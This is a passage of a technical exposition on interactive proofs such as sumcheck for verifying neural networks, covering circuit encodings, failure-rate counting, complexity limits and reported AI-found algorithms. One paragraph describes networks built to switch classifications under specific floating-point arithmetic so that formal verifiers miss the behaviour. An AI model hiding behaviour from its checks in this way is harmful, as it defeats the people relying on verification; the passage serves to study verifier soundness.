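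A property of the form "if P, then Q" fails when P is true and Q is false, so the property "if x₁ = x₂ = 0, then the output is 0" has V = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)·m. Only the inputs (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) meet the condition, and m is 0 at both, so the violation count is 0. But V is not the zero polynomial. The honest prover's first message in the sumcheck protocol is x₁ − x₁², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the violation count of 0.

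For the property "if x₁ = 1, then the output is 1", V is x₁(1 − m). V is 1 at (1,0,0), where the neuron outputs 0, and 0 at the other seven inputs, so the violation count is 1. The correct first message is now 3x₁ − 2x₁², which is 0 at x₁ = 0 and 1 at x₁ = 1. These values sum to 1, so a prover who claims a count of 0 has to send a different polynomial.

### One variable per gate

For three inputs, anyone can find m by inspection. For a whole network, one has to build V from a Boolean circuit, which is a list of gates that each combine one or two earlier bits. Four gates are enough for the neuron:

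- z₁ = x₁ and x₂
- z₂ = x₁ or x₂
- z₃ = x₃ and z₂
- z₄ = z₁ or z₃

Applying the arithmetization rules gate by gate gives

x₁x₂ + x₃(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) − x₁x₂x₃(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)

This polynomial agrees with m on all 0/1 inputs, but it has degree 2 in x₁ and x₂ because both inputs of the last gate depend on them. As with alternating quantifiers, the degree can double with each such layer, so thirty layers can push it above a billion. *NEEXP in MIP* (2019), a paper on proofs with several provers, points out that translating even a small circuit this way can produce a polynomial of very high degree.

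The standard remedy is the Tseitin transformation, which treats the gate values as variables too. The polynomial gets one factor per gate, which checks that the gate's value is correct. For the first gate it is

E₁ = z₁·x₁x₂ + (1 − z₁)(1 − x₁x₂)

On 0/1 values, E₁ is 1 if z₁ equals "x₁ and x₂" and 0 otherwise. The other gates get similar factors. The polynomial for the second property is then E₁E₂E₃E₄·x₁(1 − z₄), and the sum has 128 terms, one for each assignment of 0 or 1 to the three inputs and four gates.

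The larger sum still counts violating inputs. An input determines z₁ and z₂, which determine z₃ and then z₄, so at most one of the sixteen ways to fill in the gates makes every factor equal to 1. The input (1,0,0) gives the gate values 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the term for that input with those gate values is 1. Every other term is 0, because either the input satisfies the property or some gate has the wrong value.

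A circuit with n input bits and g gates thus becomes a sum over n + g variables. Each gate's factor contains at most three variables, each with degree 1. One more factor requires the circuit's output to be 1, so the degrees of all variables add up to at most 3g + 1. SAT solvers need clauses instead of factors, and *Faster #PPM from faster #3SAT* (2026) gives the usual bound of at most 4g + 1 clauses of up to three literals, with the same n + g variables and the same count. Sumcheck also works with the clauses, but the total degree can be about four times as high.

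Some versions of the transformation use fewer clauses by encoding only half of each gate's condition, which can change the count. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (2010), which concerns formulas that Mercedes-Benz uses to describe its products, gives the example "a or (b and c)". Five assignments satisfy this formula. Suppose a new variable z stands for "b and c", but the clauses only require that z implies b and c. When a, b and c are all true, z can be either true or false, so the count rises to six. The shortcut never turns a count of zero into a positive one, so it can be used to prove that no violating input exists, but not to prove how many there are.

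### A digit classifier in bits

Each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image needs 8 bits for its 256 grey levels, so an image is a string of 6,272 bits. The weights also need a fixed format, such as 8-bit integers. They are constants in the circuit because the claim is about one network.

Circuits add numbers column by column, as in school arithmetic. Each column has three bits, one from each number and a carry, and the next carry is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The polynomial m therefore also describes the carry in an adder. A column takes five gates, and multiplying by a fixed weight takes a few shifted additions. A ReLU, whose on/off choice makes Marabou's search tree branch, takes far fewer gates, about one per bit. In the usual format for signed integers, the leading bit is 1 for negative numbers, so the circuit only has to set the other bits to 0 when the leading bit is 1.

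Suppose the network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and ten outputs, which makes 79,400 weights. At a rough 500 gates per weight, the circuit has about 40 million gates. Checking that every pixel lies within the tolerance and that no other digit scores at least as high as 7 adds comparatively few. The protocol then has these costs:

| Quantity | Bound | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, and therefore rounds | n + g | 40 million |
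| Total degree | 3g + 1 | 120 million |
| Numbers the prover sends | n + 4g + 1 | 160 million |
| Verifier's field operations | proportional to n + g | about 1 billion |

A billion operations take a laptop about a minute. The size of the messages depends on the field. Each input contributes at most 1 to the sum, so the count cannot exceed 2^6,272, however many gate variables there are. With a prime above that bound, every number is 785 bytes long and the prover's messages total about 126 gigabytes. A random 128-bit prime reduces the total to 2.6 gigabytes, and the verifier still accepts a false claim with probability below 10^−30.

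These are the verifier's costs only. An honest prover that simply adds up the terms would have to go through 2^6,272 images.

SAT solvers have been used on translations like this for years, mostly for binarized networks, whose weights and activations each take only two values. A neuron in these networks counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights and compares the count with a threshold, much like the three-input neuron above. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave an exact Boolean encoding and used it to check robustness on handwritten digits. It noted that weights with more bits were possible in principle but harder to scale. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) likewise rounded the inputs to avoid encoding ordinary arithmetic, which it described as computationally demanding. A larger formula can make a solver's search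 far longer, but the extra gates only multiply the sumcheck verifier's work by a constant.

### Lowering the degree without new variables

Instead of using gate variables, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, lower the degree after each gate by replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself. This has the same effect as replacing polynomials with straight lines in the proof of Shamir's theorem. In the neuron's gate-by-gate polynomial, the last product multiplies out to x₁²x₂x₃ + x₁x₂²x₃ − x₁²x₂²x₃. Lowering the powers turns it into x₁x₂x₃, and the whole expression becomes m.

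Doing this for every variable after every "and" and "or" keeps the degree of each intermediate polynomial at most 2 in any variable. The final polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable, so its value with every variable set to ½ is the average of its values on all 0/1 inputs. For the neuron, m(½, ½, ½) = ¾ − ¼ = ½, so it outputs 1 on half of the eight inputs. A finite field also contains a ½ (it is 9 in the integers mod 17, because 2·9 = 18 = 1), so the prover can state the count as the value of a polynomial at a single point.

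The disadvantage is that each gate needs one reduction for every input bit that affects it, and in the proof of Shamir's theorem every reduction takes its own round. For the digit classifier this could mean 6,272 × 40 million rounds, or about 2.5 × 10^11, compared with 40 million rounds with gate variables. Gate variables are therefore better for the verifier, but Couillard and colleagues chose this method to help the prover, because its polynomials match the data structures that some solvers already build.

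### Real numbers and the deployed network

Marabou and most other network verifiers treat inputs and weights as real numbers, while the circuit describes finite-precision arithmetic. A claim can be true in one and false in the other. A computer normally uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations and on the precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision, with rounding downwards, the result is 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. Also from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

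An attacker can exploit this. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such expressions to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and that switch their classifications in a chosen environment. The switch never triggers in real-number arithmetic, so a proof about the real-number network can be correct and still miss the behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including ones that account carefully for their own rounding errors. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would also miss the switch, because it analyses the real-number function instead of the one that actually runs. Real-number verifiers can also err in the other direction. Cordeiro and colleagues report that some violating inputs these verifiers found on standard benchmarks may not violate the property when a floating-point version of the network runs on them.

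A Boolean circuit can reproduce floating-point rounding exactly, but only if the order of operations is known, and often it isn't. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not specify the order, and the software may choose between several algorithms for the same layer. If one could list the possible orders, the circuit could take the choice of order as extra input bits, and a sum of 0 would then show that the property holds for every input under every order. A large layer has an enormous number of possible orders, but the circuit's size depends on how many bits are needed to describe them.

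A network that uses integers is easier to deploy because the order of additions makes no difference, provided that the format has enough bits to avoid overflow. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends such networks as one remedy. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of binary places, as a possible route to proofs that hold in practice. The rounded network is a different function from the original, so the proof has to be about the rounded network, and that same network has to be deployed.

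Claims about real-valued inputs can also become sums. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the problem is a linear program, and a polynomial-size circuit can decide whether that program has a solution that violates the property. The sum of this circuit's outputs over all on/off patterns is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the property. For an ACAS Xu network, the circuit would need only 300 input bits, one per ReLU, but it would have to contain a complete linear-programming algorithm in exact arithmetic. The sum would also count patterns instead of inputs, so a positive sum would be a poor measure of how often the network fails.

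### Exact counts and failure rates

The sumcheck protocol can also check sums other than 0. If exactly 8,951 inputs violate a property, the verifier can confirm that count with the same error bound, and will almost certainly reject a claim of 8,950. When the verifier uses a random prime smaller than the largest possible count, the prover has to state the count before it learns the prime. Otherwise it could add a multiple of the prime to the true count without changing the sum in the field. Dividing the confirmed count by the number of inputs in R gives an exact failure rate.

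*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find this number, and calls its share of all possible inputs the violation rate. The figure of 8,951 comes from the paper's toy network, which has two inputs between 0 and 1. In steps of 0.01 there are 10,201 possible pairs, so the violation rate is 87.7%.

Marzari and colleagues show that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the short certificates of an instance of an NP problem, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. The proof uses Katz and colleagues' translation of formulas into networks and matches each satisfying assignment with one violating input. The two counts are equal only if intermediate values such as 0.4 cannot also produce violations, so the proof relies on a gadget from Sälzer and Lange that admits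 only 0 and 1. Marzari and colleagues also assume that each input can take only finitely many values, because a region of real numbers could contain infinitely many violating inputs.

The exact algorithm uses a network verifier to check whether a region contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, the algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes. It did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs, or on ACAS Xu.

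They therefore also offer a randomised method. It finds some violating inputs, splits the region at their median, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the exact algorithm can handle the remaining region in a fraction of a second. It then scales the result up to the full region and lowers it slightly. A single run can easily give too high an answer, but the smallest of 350 runs exceeds the true rate with probability at most 0.8%. Running the method on the safe inputs gives an upper bound in the same way. For one ACAS Xu network, the method took four hours to bound the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of 99% for such intervals, but either end could be wrong, so the two error probabilities add up and the guarantee is closer to 98.4%.

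Plain random sampling does better at these rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 2.65 million random inputs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 99% confidence. A network as small as ACAS Xu can process that many in seconds. Sampling also needs no circuit, prover or access to the weights, and it tests the deployed network with whatever arithmetic it uses.

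Random sampling becomes useless when the violation rate is very small. If a fraction p of all inputs violates the property, the chance that N random inputs are all safe is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). A million safe samples show with 99% confidence that p is below about 4.6 in a million, and lowering this bound tenfold takes ten times as many samples. A sumcheck proof can show that p is zero, which no feasible number of samples can do.

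Whether the difference between a tiny failure rate and zero matters depends on how inputs arise. If they are random, a rate of one in a trillion may be acceptable. But a deliberate search can find violating inputs that random sampling would practically never reach, and the changes to images that Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 came from such a search. The counted rate also weights every image in R equally, although some occur far more often in practice. If a program can generate inputs with realistic frequencies from random bits, the circuit can include that program and the sum can run over its random bits. The result is then the failure rate on the inputs the program generates, which may still differ from those the network receives in use.

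### What has to be formal

The translation uses the weights at every step. The verifier computes a factor for every gate in its last check, so it needs the complete circuit. It also needs some assurance that the network in use has the same weights. A regulator who can only query a company's model can sample its outputs but cannot carry out this check.

The property has to be formal too, because part of the circuit must compute whether each possible output is acceptable. The nine original properties for ACAS Xu came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Each consists of ranges for the five measurements and a condition on the advice, and can be expressed with a few comparisons. The set of inputs needs an equally exact definition, such as "every pixel is within two grey levels of this image".

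Another example is the claim that a language model never gives dangerous advice. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), at 16 bits per token, has 16,000 bits, less than three times as many as the image, so the length of the input is not the problem. If the model chooses its words at random, the random bits can be additional inputs. The circuit for a large model would be gigantic, but its size would be roughly proportional to the number of arithmetic operations the model performs.

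The translation fails because nobody can write the part of the circuit that recognises dangerous advice. An answer of "yes" can be harmless or deadly depending on the question, and sometimes on facts about the person asking that aren't in the conversation. For example, a dose of medicine that is right for an adult can harm a child. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also disagree among themselves about which advice is too risky to give.

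A developer could use a second network, trained on human ratings, to make this decision. The property would then be formal, and a count of 0 would mean that the second network never flags an answer from the first. The count would not include dangerous answers that the second network wrongly approves. Ruling those out would require a proof that the second network classifies every answer correctly, which again requires a definition of dangerous advice.

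The set of inputs raises a similar difficulty. "All prompts of up to 1,000 tokens" is a formal set, but most are gibberish, and a single strange answer to one of them would refute the claim. Restricting the claim to prompts that people might plausibly write would exclude the gibberish, but no formal definition of these prompts exists. For images, researchers use small regions around known examples, but this doesn't work for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning and call for a different answer.

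Some claims about language models can be turned into sums. For example, "the model never outputs this password" can be, because a circuit can compare the output with the password using a few gates per character. However, the claim would still hold if the model spelled the password backwards.

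## How much the prover must compute, and why the exchange cannot be made short

The definition of an interactive proof puts no limit on the prover's computing time, and the honest sumcheck prover needs a lot of it. The exchange also takes one round per variable, and at the end only the verifier has reason to believe the claim. Theorists have looked for protocols without these drawbacks and have found evidence that most of the drawbacks are unavoidable.

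### What the honest prover adds up

If the polynomial in the first message has degree d, the prover must compute its values at d + 1 points, and each value is a sum of 2^(n−1) terms. The number of terms halves with every round, so the whole proof takes about (d + 1)·2^n evaluations of the formula's polynomial. Even without the factor d + 1, a computer that does a billion evaluations per second needs 13 days for 50 variables and 37 years for 60.

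A SAT solver can often finish much sooner. Suppose a formula requires x₁ to be true, x₁ to imply x₂, x₂ to imply x₃, and so on up to x₃₀₀, but also requires x₃₀₀ to be false. Resolution, an inference rule behind many solvers' proofs, combines "A or x" with "B or not x" into "A or B". Applying it 300 times along the chain gives a contradiction, whereas the truth table has 2^300 rows. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the provers in the original protocols take exponential time even in the best case. A company using one of those protocols could refute a customer's formula in seconds and still have to build the truth table to convince the customer.

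The prover may use any shortcut that gives the right sums, and the chain is regular enough to allow one. But some formulas are trivial to refute and still force the prover to solve a hard problem. Take any formula φ, add a new variable z, and form "φ and z and not z". This is obviously unsatisfiable. Its polynomial is the polynomial of φ multiplied by z(1 − z), so if z comes first, the honest prover's first message is

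s₁(z) = N·(z − z²)

where N is the number of satisfying assignments of φ. If φ is "x₁ or x₂", for example, N is 3 and the message is 3z − 3z². A prover that put 4 in place of 3 would pass the first check, because z − z² is 0 at both 0 and 1, but the verifier would almost certainly reject it later if the field is large. The prover must therefore count the satisfying assignments of φ, which have nothing to do with the contradiction. In this case the two parties could agree to leave φ out. In a less transparent formula, the contradiction may involve most of the clauses.

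Czerner and colleagues therefore look for competitive provers, whose work stays within a polynomial factor of a given solver's. No protocol for UNSAT can have a polynomial-time prover unless randomised polynomial-time programs can solve every problem in NP. With such a prover, anyone could decide UNSAT by running both sides of the protocol and seeing whether the verifier accepts.

### Deciding and counting

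Deciding whether N is zero is a coNP problem, while computing N is a #P problem. Theorists have strong evidence that counting is much harder than deciding. The evidence involves the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts statements by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate. NP and coNP, with one quantifier each, form the first level. The second level includes statements such as "some change to the output weights makes the network safe on every input in R". Most theorists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below do not.

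In 1989 Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. If answers to NP questions were enough to compute those counts, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. A prover that can only decide NP questions is therefore probably too weak for sumcheck. Work that Larry Stockmeyer began in 1983 shows that a randomised program with access to answers to NP questions can estimate N to within a few percent, but an estimate doesn't help because the verifier compares exact values in a finite field.

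A different protocol might still manage with the weaker prover. Proving that a formula is satisfiable is easy for this prover. It asks whether the formula remains satisfiable with x₁ true, fixes x₁ based on the answer, and repeats this for each variable until it has a satisfying assignment after n questions. This method doesn't work for unsatisfiable formulas, which have no such assignment. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994), by Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser, studies the general problem, where the prover gets polynomial time plus answers to questions about the same problem it is proving things about. Under an unproven assumption about problems that take double-exponential time, the paper constructs problems in NP for which no such prover suffices, so proving an answer can be harder than finding it.

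Their constructed problems are artificial, and the result leaves the question open for UNSAT. A protocol for UNSAT with this kind of prover would also yield a program checker, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's term for a fast test that, in this case, would check a SAT solver's answer on one formula by running the same solver on other formulas. Theorists have looked for a checker for SAT since 1989 without success.

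The prover's work in the protocol for permanents may soon have a firmer lower bound. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released claimed proofs that computing the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in the 1970s. Anthropic's bound for an n by n table grows like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent, which is more than any polynomial but far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method. If the proofs are correct, an honest prover in that protocol needs more than polynomially many arithmetic operations. The bound doesn't cover programs that also work on the individual bits of the numbers.

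### Fewer rounds

The sumcheck prover can save rounds by sending a polynomial in k variables, which removes all k at once, but a polynomial of degree d in each variable has up to (d + 1)^k coefficients. Suppose a formula with 300 variables has degree 10 in each. With one variable per round, the prover sends 3,300 coefficients in total. With three per round, it needs 100 rounds, but each message has 1,331 coefficients and the total rises to 133,100. With ten per round, a single message has about 26 billion coefficients. If the messages must stay polynomial in length, this method can handle only about log n variables at a time.

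Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that no protocol for UNSAT can have a constant number of rounds unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Their proof uses László Babai's method of swapping the order of the prover's message and the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose the prover sends 100 bits, the verifier then tosses coins, and repetition has reduced the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−200. If the verifier tosses its coins first instead, the prover can pick the best of 2^100 messages for those coins, but the chance that any of them gets a false claim accepted is still at most 2^100 · 2^−200 = 2^−100.

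Repeated swapping turns any protocol with a constant number of rounds into one with two messages, in which the verifier sends random coins and the prover replies. The repetitions in each swap lengthen the messages by a polynomial factor, so their length stays polynomial after a constant number of swaps but may not after n swaps.

Suppose UNSAT had such a two-message protocol, and take the statement that some change to the output weights makes a network safe on every input in R. The prover could name the change and then prove that the changed network is safe on every input in R. One more swap lets the verifier send its coins first, so that the prover's reply contains both the change and the proof. This turns "there exists a change such that for all inputs …" into "for almost all coins there exists a reply …", and a standard refinement removes the "almost". Any "there exists … for all" statement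 could then be rewritten as a "for all … there exists" statement, and the same method would reduce longer alternations to two quantifiers.

This is evidence, not proof, because nobody has ruled out that the hierarchy collapses. Alan Selman and Samik Sengupta extended the evidence in 2004 by showing that if the number of rounds for a coNP-complete problem grew only like a power of log n, a similar hierarchy for exponential time would collapse. There is still a wide gap between the round counts these results cover and the n/log n rounds that sumcheck achieves by grouping variables.

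### Fewer bits

Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad (1998) asked how a problem's difficulty limits how short its interactive proofs can be. If a whole conversation has at most c bits, there are at most about 2^c possible conversations, and a randomised program can arrange them in a tree. The program samples the verifier's coins to estimate how likely each of the verifier's messages is and how often each conversation ends in acceptance. It then works backwards from the ends, choosing the best reply at each of the prover's turns. The result shows how often the best possible prover would succeed, and therefore whether the claim is true. The program takes time 2^O(c) multiplied by a polynomial in the input length.

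If about log n bits were enough for UNSAT, this program would solve it in polynomial time. A stronger limit requires a stronger assumption about how hard the problem is. The usual choice was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three literals per clause, takes time at least 2^(δn) for some fixed δ > 0. If this also holds for randomised programs, the conversation must be at least a constant times n bits long.

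Sumcheck comes close to that limit. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals, the verifier can pick a random 40-bit prime instead of a 301-bit one. The prover's 3,300 numbers then total about 17 kilobytes, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below one in a hundred million. If the number of clauses per variable stays constant, this total grows like n log n.

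Interaction does little to shorten proofs of satisfiability either. A satisfying assignment has n bits. Goldreich, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson showed in 2002 that if a prover could convince a questioning verifier with only about log n bits, UNSAT would have a constant-round protocol, and the hierarchy would collapse by the theorem of 1987. In outline, a prover of unsatisfiability has to show that no sequence of replies would persuade the original verifier often enough. Because the replies total only about log n bits, there are polynomially many sequences. The prover can therefore state how many of the verifier's coin strings lead to each, and the verifier can check these counts with known constant-round protocols for estimating the sizes of sets.

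### One long message

In *Strong ETH Breaks with Merlin and Arthur* (2016), Ryan Williams replaces all the rounds with one written proof of unsatisfiability, but the proof is very long, about 2^(n/2). Theorists call this kind of proof a Merlin–Arthur protocol. In the standard definition, which *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) uses, Merlin sends a single text and Arthur then tosses coins to check it.

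Williams splits the variables into two halves and labels each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to the first half with a different field element. For each variable in this half, there is a polynomial in a new variable t that, at each label, equals the variable's bit in the corresponding assignment. Together these polynomials describe a curve through all the assignments to the first half. The prover substitutes them into the formula's polynomial g, sums over the assignments to the second half, and sends the resulting polynomial R(t). If g has total degree D in the first half of the variables, R has degree below D·2^(n/2).

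The value of R at each label is the number of ways to complete that label's assignment to a satisfying one. The verifier evaluates R at all the labels and checks that the values add up to 0. To check that R is the right polynomial, it draws a random t, finds the curve's point at t, adds up g over the 2^(n/2) assignments to the second half, and compares the sum with R(t). Two different polynomials of this degree agree at a random t with probability below D·2^(n/2)/|F|, the same kind of bound as in sumcheck.

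In the three-clause example with two variables, each half has one variable and the curve is simply x₁ = t. The proof is then R(t) = t − t², the same polynomial as the first sumcheck message. With more variables the methods differ greatly in cost. The following figures are for 50 variables and 200 clauses of three literals, with half of the literals in each half of the variables and a 64-bit prime:

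| Method | Messages from the prover | Total length | Evaluations of g by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | 50 | 5 kilobytes | 1 |
| Williams's proof | 1 | 80 gigabytes | 34 million |
| Truth table, no prover | 0 | 0 | 10^15 |

The verifier must also process the 80 gigabytes, but in time nearly proportional to their length. Williams's prover does no less work than the sumcheck prover, since it still needs about D·2^n evaluations. For the digit classifier, whose images have 6,272 bits, the proof would contain more than 2^3,136 numbers. The result mattered mainly because it refuted a conjecture that no one-message proof could be checked this much faster than exhaustive search.

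### Why a transcript convinces nobody else

Unlike sumcheck, Williams's proof needs no conversation, and anyone can check the file with fresh coin flips. A sumcheck transcript gives a third person no more evidence than Anna's list of coin flips does.

A prover who knew the first challenge in advance could falsely convince the verifier that the two-clause formula is unsatisfiable. A forger who writes both sides of the conversation knows every challenge, and needs no help from a powerful prover even when the formula has many variables. The forger can choose all the challenges first, make the early messages consistent with each other, and correct the false value before the final check.

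No redesign of the protocol can make all such transcripts convincing on their own unless NP = coNP, because a short transcript that a third party could check without randomness, and that nobody could forge for a false claim, would be a short certificate. So an inspector who has questioned a developer's prover about a safety claim can be nearly certain of the result, but an insurer who later reads the inspector's records must trust that the inspector drew the challenges honestly and did not work with the developer.

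The insurer could help draw the challenges, or all parties could use a public source of random numbers, provided the prover publishes each message before the next number appears. If the source issues one number per minute, the exchange would take five hours for a formula with 300 variables and 76 years for the digit classifier, which needs 40 million rounds. Cryptography can remove the interaction, but the resulting proof is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

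### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, two AI companies claimed that ETH is false. OpenAI announced *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* on 26 October, and Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with its model Claude as the named author, a few hours later. Both companies date the discovery by their models to 16 October, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Each algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with at most k literals per clause, for any fixed k, in time

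2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is what ETH rules out.

The proofs are probably correct, but they were still under review in November. Both papers come with files for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's Lean files confirm a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but that this bound would still refute ETH. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expects the proof to hold, but told reporters that people must still check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim.

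Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams lead an independent review of OpenAI's proof and, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, have warned that their involvement does not certify it. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described their verdict as pending. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called both results claims. But Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, already treat ETH as refuted and work out which of the many theorems that assumed it can be saved.

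OpenAI's paper contains two methods. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the simpler one with the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), which has five satisfying assignments. Because the clauses share x₂, their solutions cannot be counted separately. The method replaces x₂ in the second clause by (1 − T)x₂ + T·x₃, where T is a new parameter, and the sum over all assignments becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃, so the problem splits into two small ones with three solutions and one solution, and the sum is 3 · 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, and following the line back to T = 0 gives the answer, 5. For large formulas, it is hard to find values of T that split the problem into small parts while keeping the degree in T low enough to reconstruct the polynomial. The bound above comes from the paper's other method, which combines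 small tables of numbers along a network.

If the results are right, anyone can confirm without a prover that such a formula is unsatisfiable, and for very large n this takes less time than reading Williams's proof. But the running time is still far from polynomial, so the algorithms give no short certificates and do not settle whether NP = coNP. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, and show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Under the randomised version of this hypothesis, Goldreich and Håstad's argument still implies that any interactive proof for UNSAT needs more than n^0.99 bits.

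The new algorithms count satisfying assignments, but the sumcheck prover has to compute a weighted sum after the first challenge, because x₁ then has a value such as 3 instead of 0 or 1. Extra true/false variables could represent the weights and turn the sum back into a count, but each weight would need about log n bits, and with n log n variables the bound is worse than 2^n. It may be possible to adapt the algorithms instead. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows that with tables of integers, Anthropic's method can also count how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j. Tables of field elements might work similarly, and a sumcheck prover could then also run in subexponential time.

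None of this would speed up a real proof. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant hidden in the O. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the general bound would beat exhaustive search only above 10^126 variables. They also extract the actual constants for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, where the proof guarantees no gain until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. For Anthropic's algorithm, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no method of the same type gains on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

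The bound is especially bad for neural networks because it depends on all the variables in the formula, including one for each gate. The digit classifier's formula has about 40 million variables. OpenAI's better bound, for formulas with few clauses per variable, is 2^O(n/√(log n)). Even with a hidden constant of 1, its exponent would be about 9.6 million, compared with 6,272 for trying every possible image.

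## Interactive protocols built on working solvers

SAT solvers routinely refute formulas far too large for any sumcheck prover, and they log a proof as they run. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that nobody can split the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Their proof took about 200 terabytes. That is an extreme case, but Czerner and colleagues note that current solvers can produce logs of hundreds of gigabytes. A checker has to read the whole log, and 200 terabytes take more than 18 days to transfer at one gigabit per second.

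Since 2023, Philipp Czerner, Javier Esparza and several co-authors have published three interactive proof protocols, each built on a different solving algorithm. They imagine a customer with a laptop who sends a formula to a company with a powerful server. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the company returns a log that may be too large for the laptop to store. With an interactive proof, the company could keep the log and answer questions about it.

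### Competitive provers

Let T(x) be the time a solving algorithm takes on a formula x of length n. A protocol is competitive with that algorithm if, for some fixed polynomial p, the honest prover needs at most p(n)·T(x) steps on every formula x. The bound applies to each formula separately, so the honest prover must also be fast on every formula that the algorithm refutes quickly. The original sumcheck protocol is not competitive with resolution.

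A protocol can satisfy the definition and still be of little use. A polynomial factor such as n² can be too large in practice, and the protocol can be competitive with an algorithm that nobody wants to use.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a formula as a flow chart. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "true" or "false". The variables come in the same order on every path, and identical parts of the chart appear only once.

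A three-input neuron that outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1 has a decision diagram with four nodes. The top node branches on x₁. If x₁ is 0, the rest of the diagram computes "x₂ and x₃", and if x₁ is 1, it computes "x₂ or x₃". Both parts use the same node for x₃. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least 50 of its 99 inputs are 1 takes 2,500 nodes, while its truth table has 2^99 rows.

Couillard and colleagues use the diagram to evaluate polynomials. "True" has the value 1 and "false" the value 0. A node for the variable x has the value (1 − x)·A + x·B, where A is the value at its 0 exit and B the value at its 1 exit. If x is 0 or 1, this simply selects an exit, but the rule also works for any other field element. Suppose the verifier wants the neuron's polynomial at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and x₃ = 2 in the integers mod 17:

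- The node for x₃ has the value 2.
- The node for "x₂ and x₃" has the value (1 − 5)·0 + 5·2 = 10.
- The node for "x₂ or x₃" has the value (1 − 5)·2 + 5·1 = −3.
- The top node has the value (1 − 3)·10 + 3·(−3) = −29, or 5 mod 17.

The formula for m also gives 15 + 6 + 10 − 60 = −29. For the neuron with 99 inputs, the prover would need 2,500 such steps, one per node.

The solver builds a diagram for every gate of a circuit, starting at the inputs, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the last diagram consists of "false" alone. The verifier works backward from a claim about the output, replacing each claim about a gate with claims about the gate's inputs. The protocol lowers the powers of one variable at a time, so the verifier also asks about intermediate polynomials that still have degree 2 in the remaining variables, which no ordinary diagram can represent.

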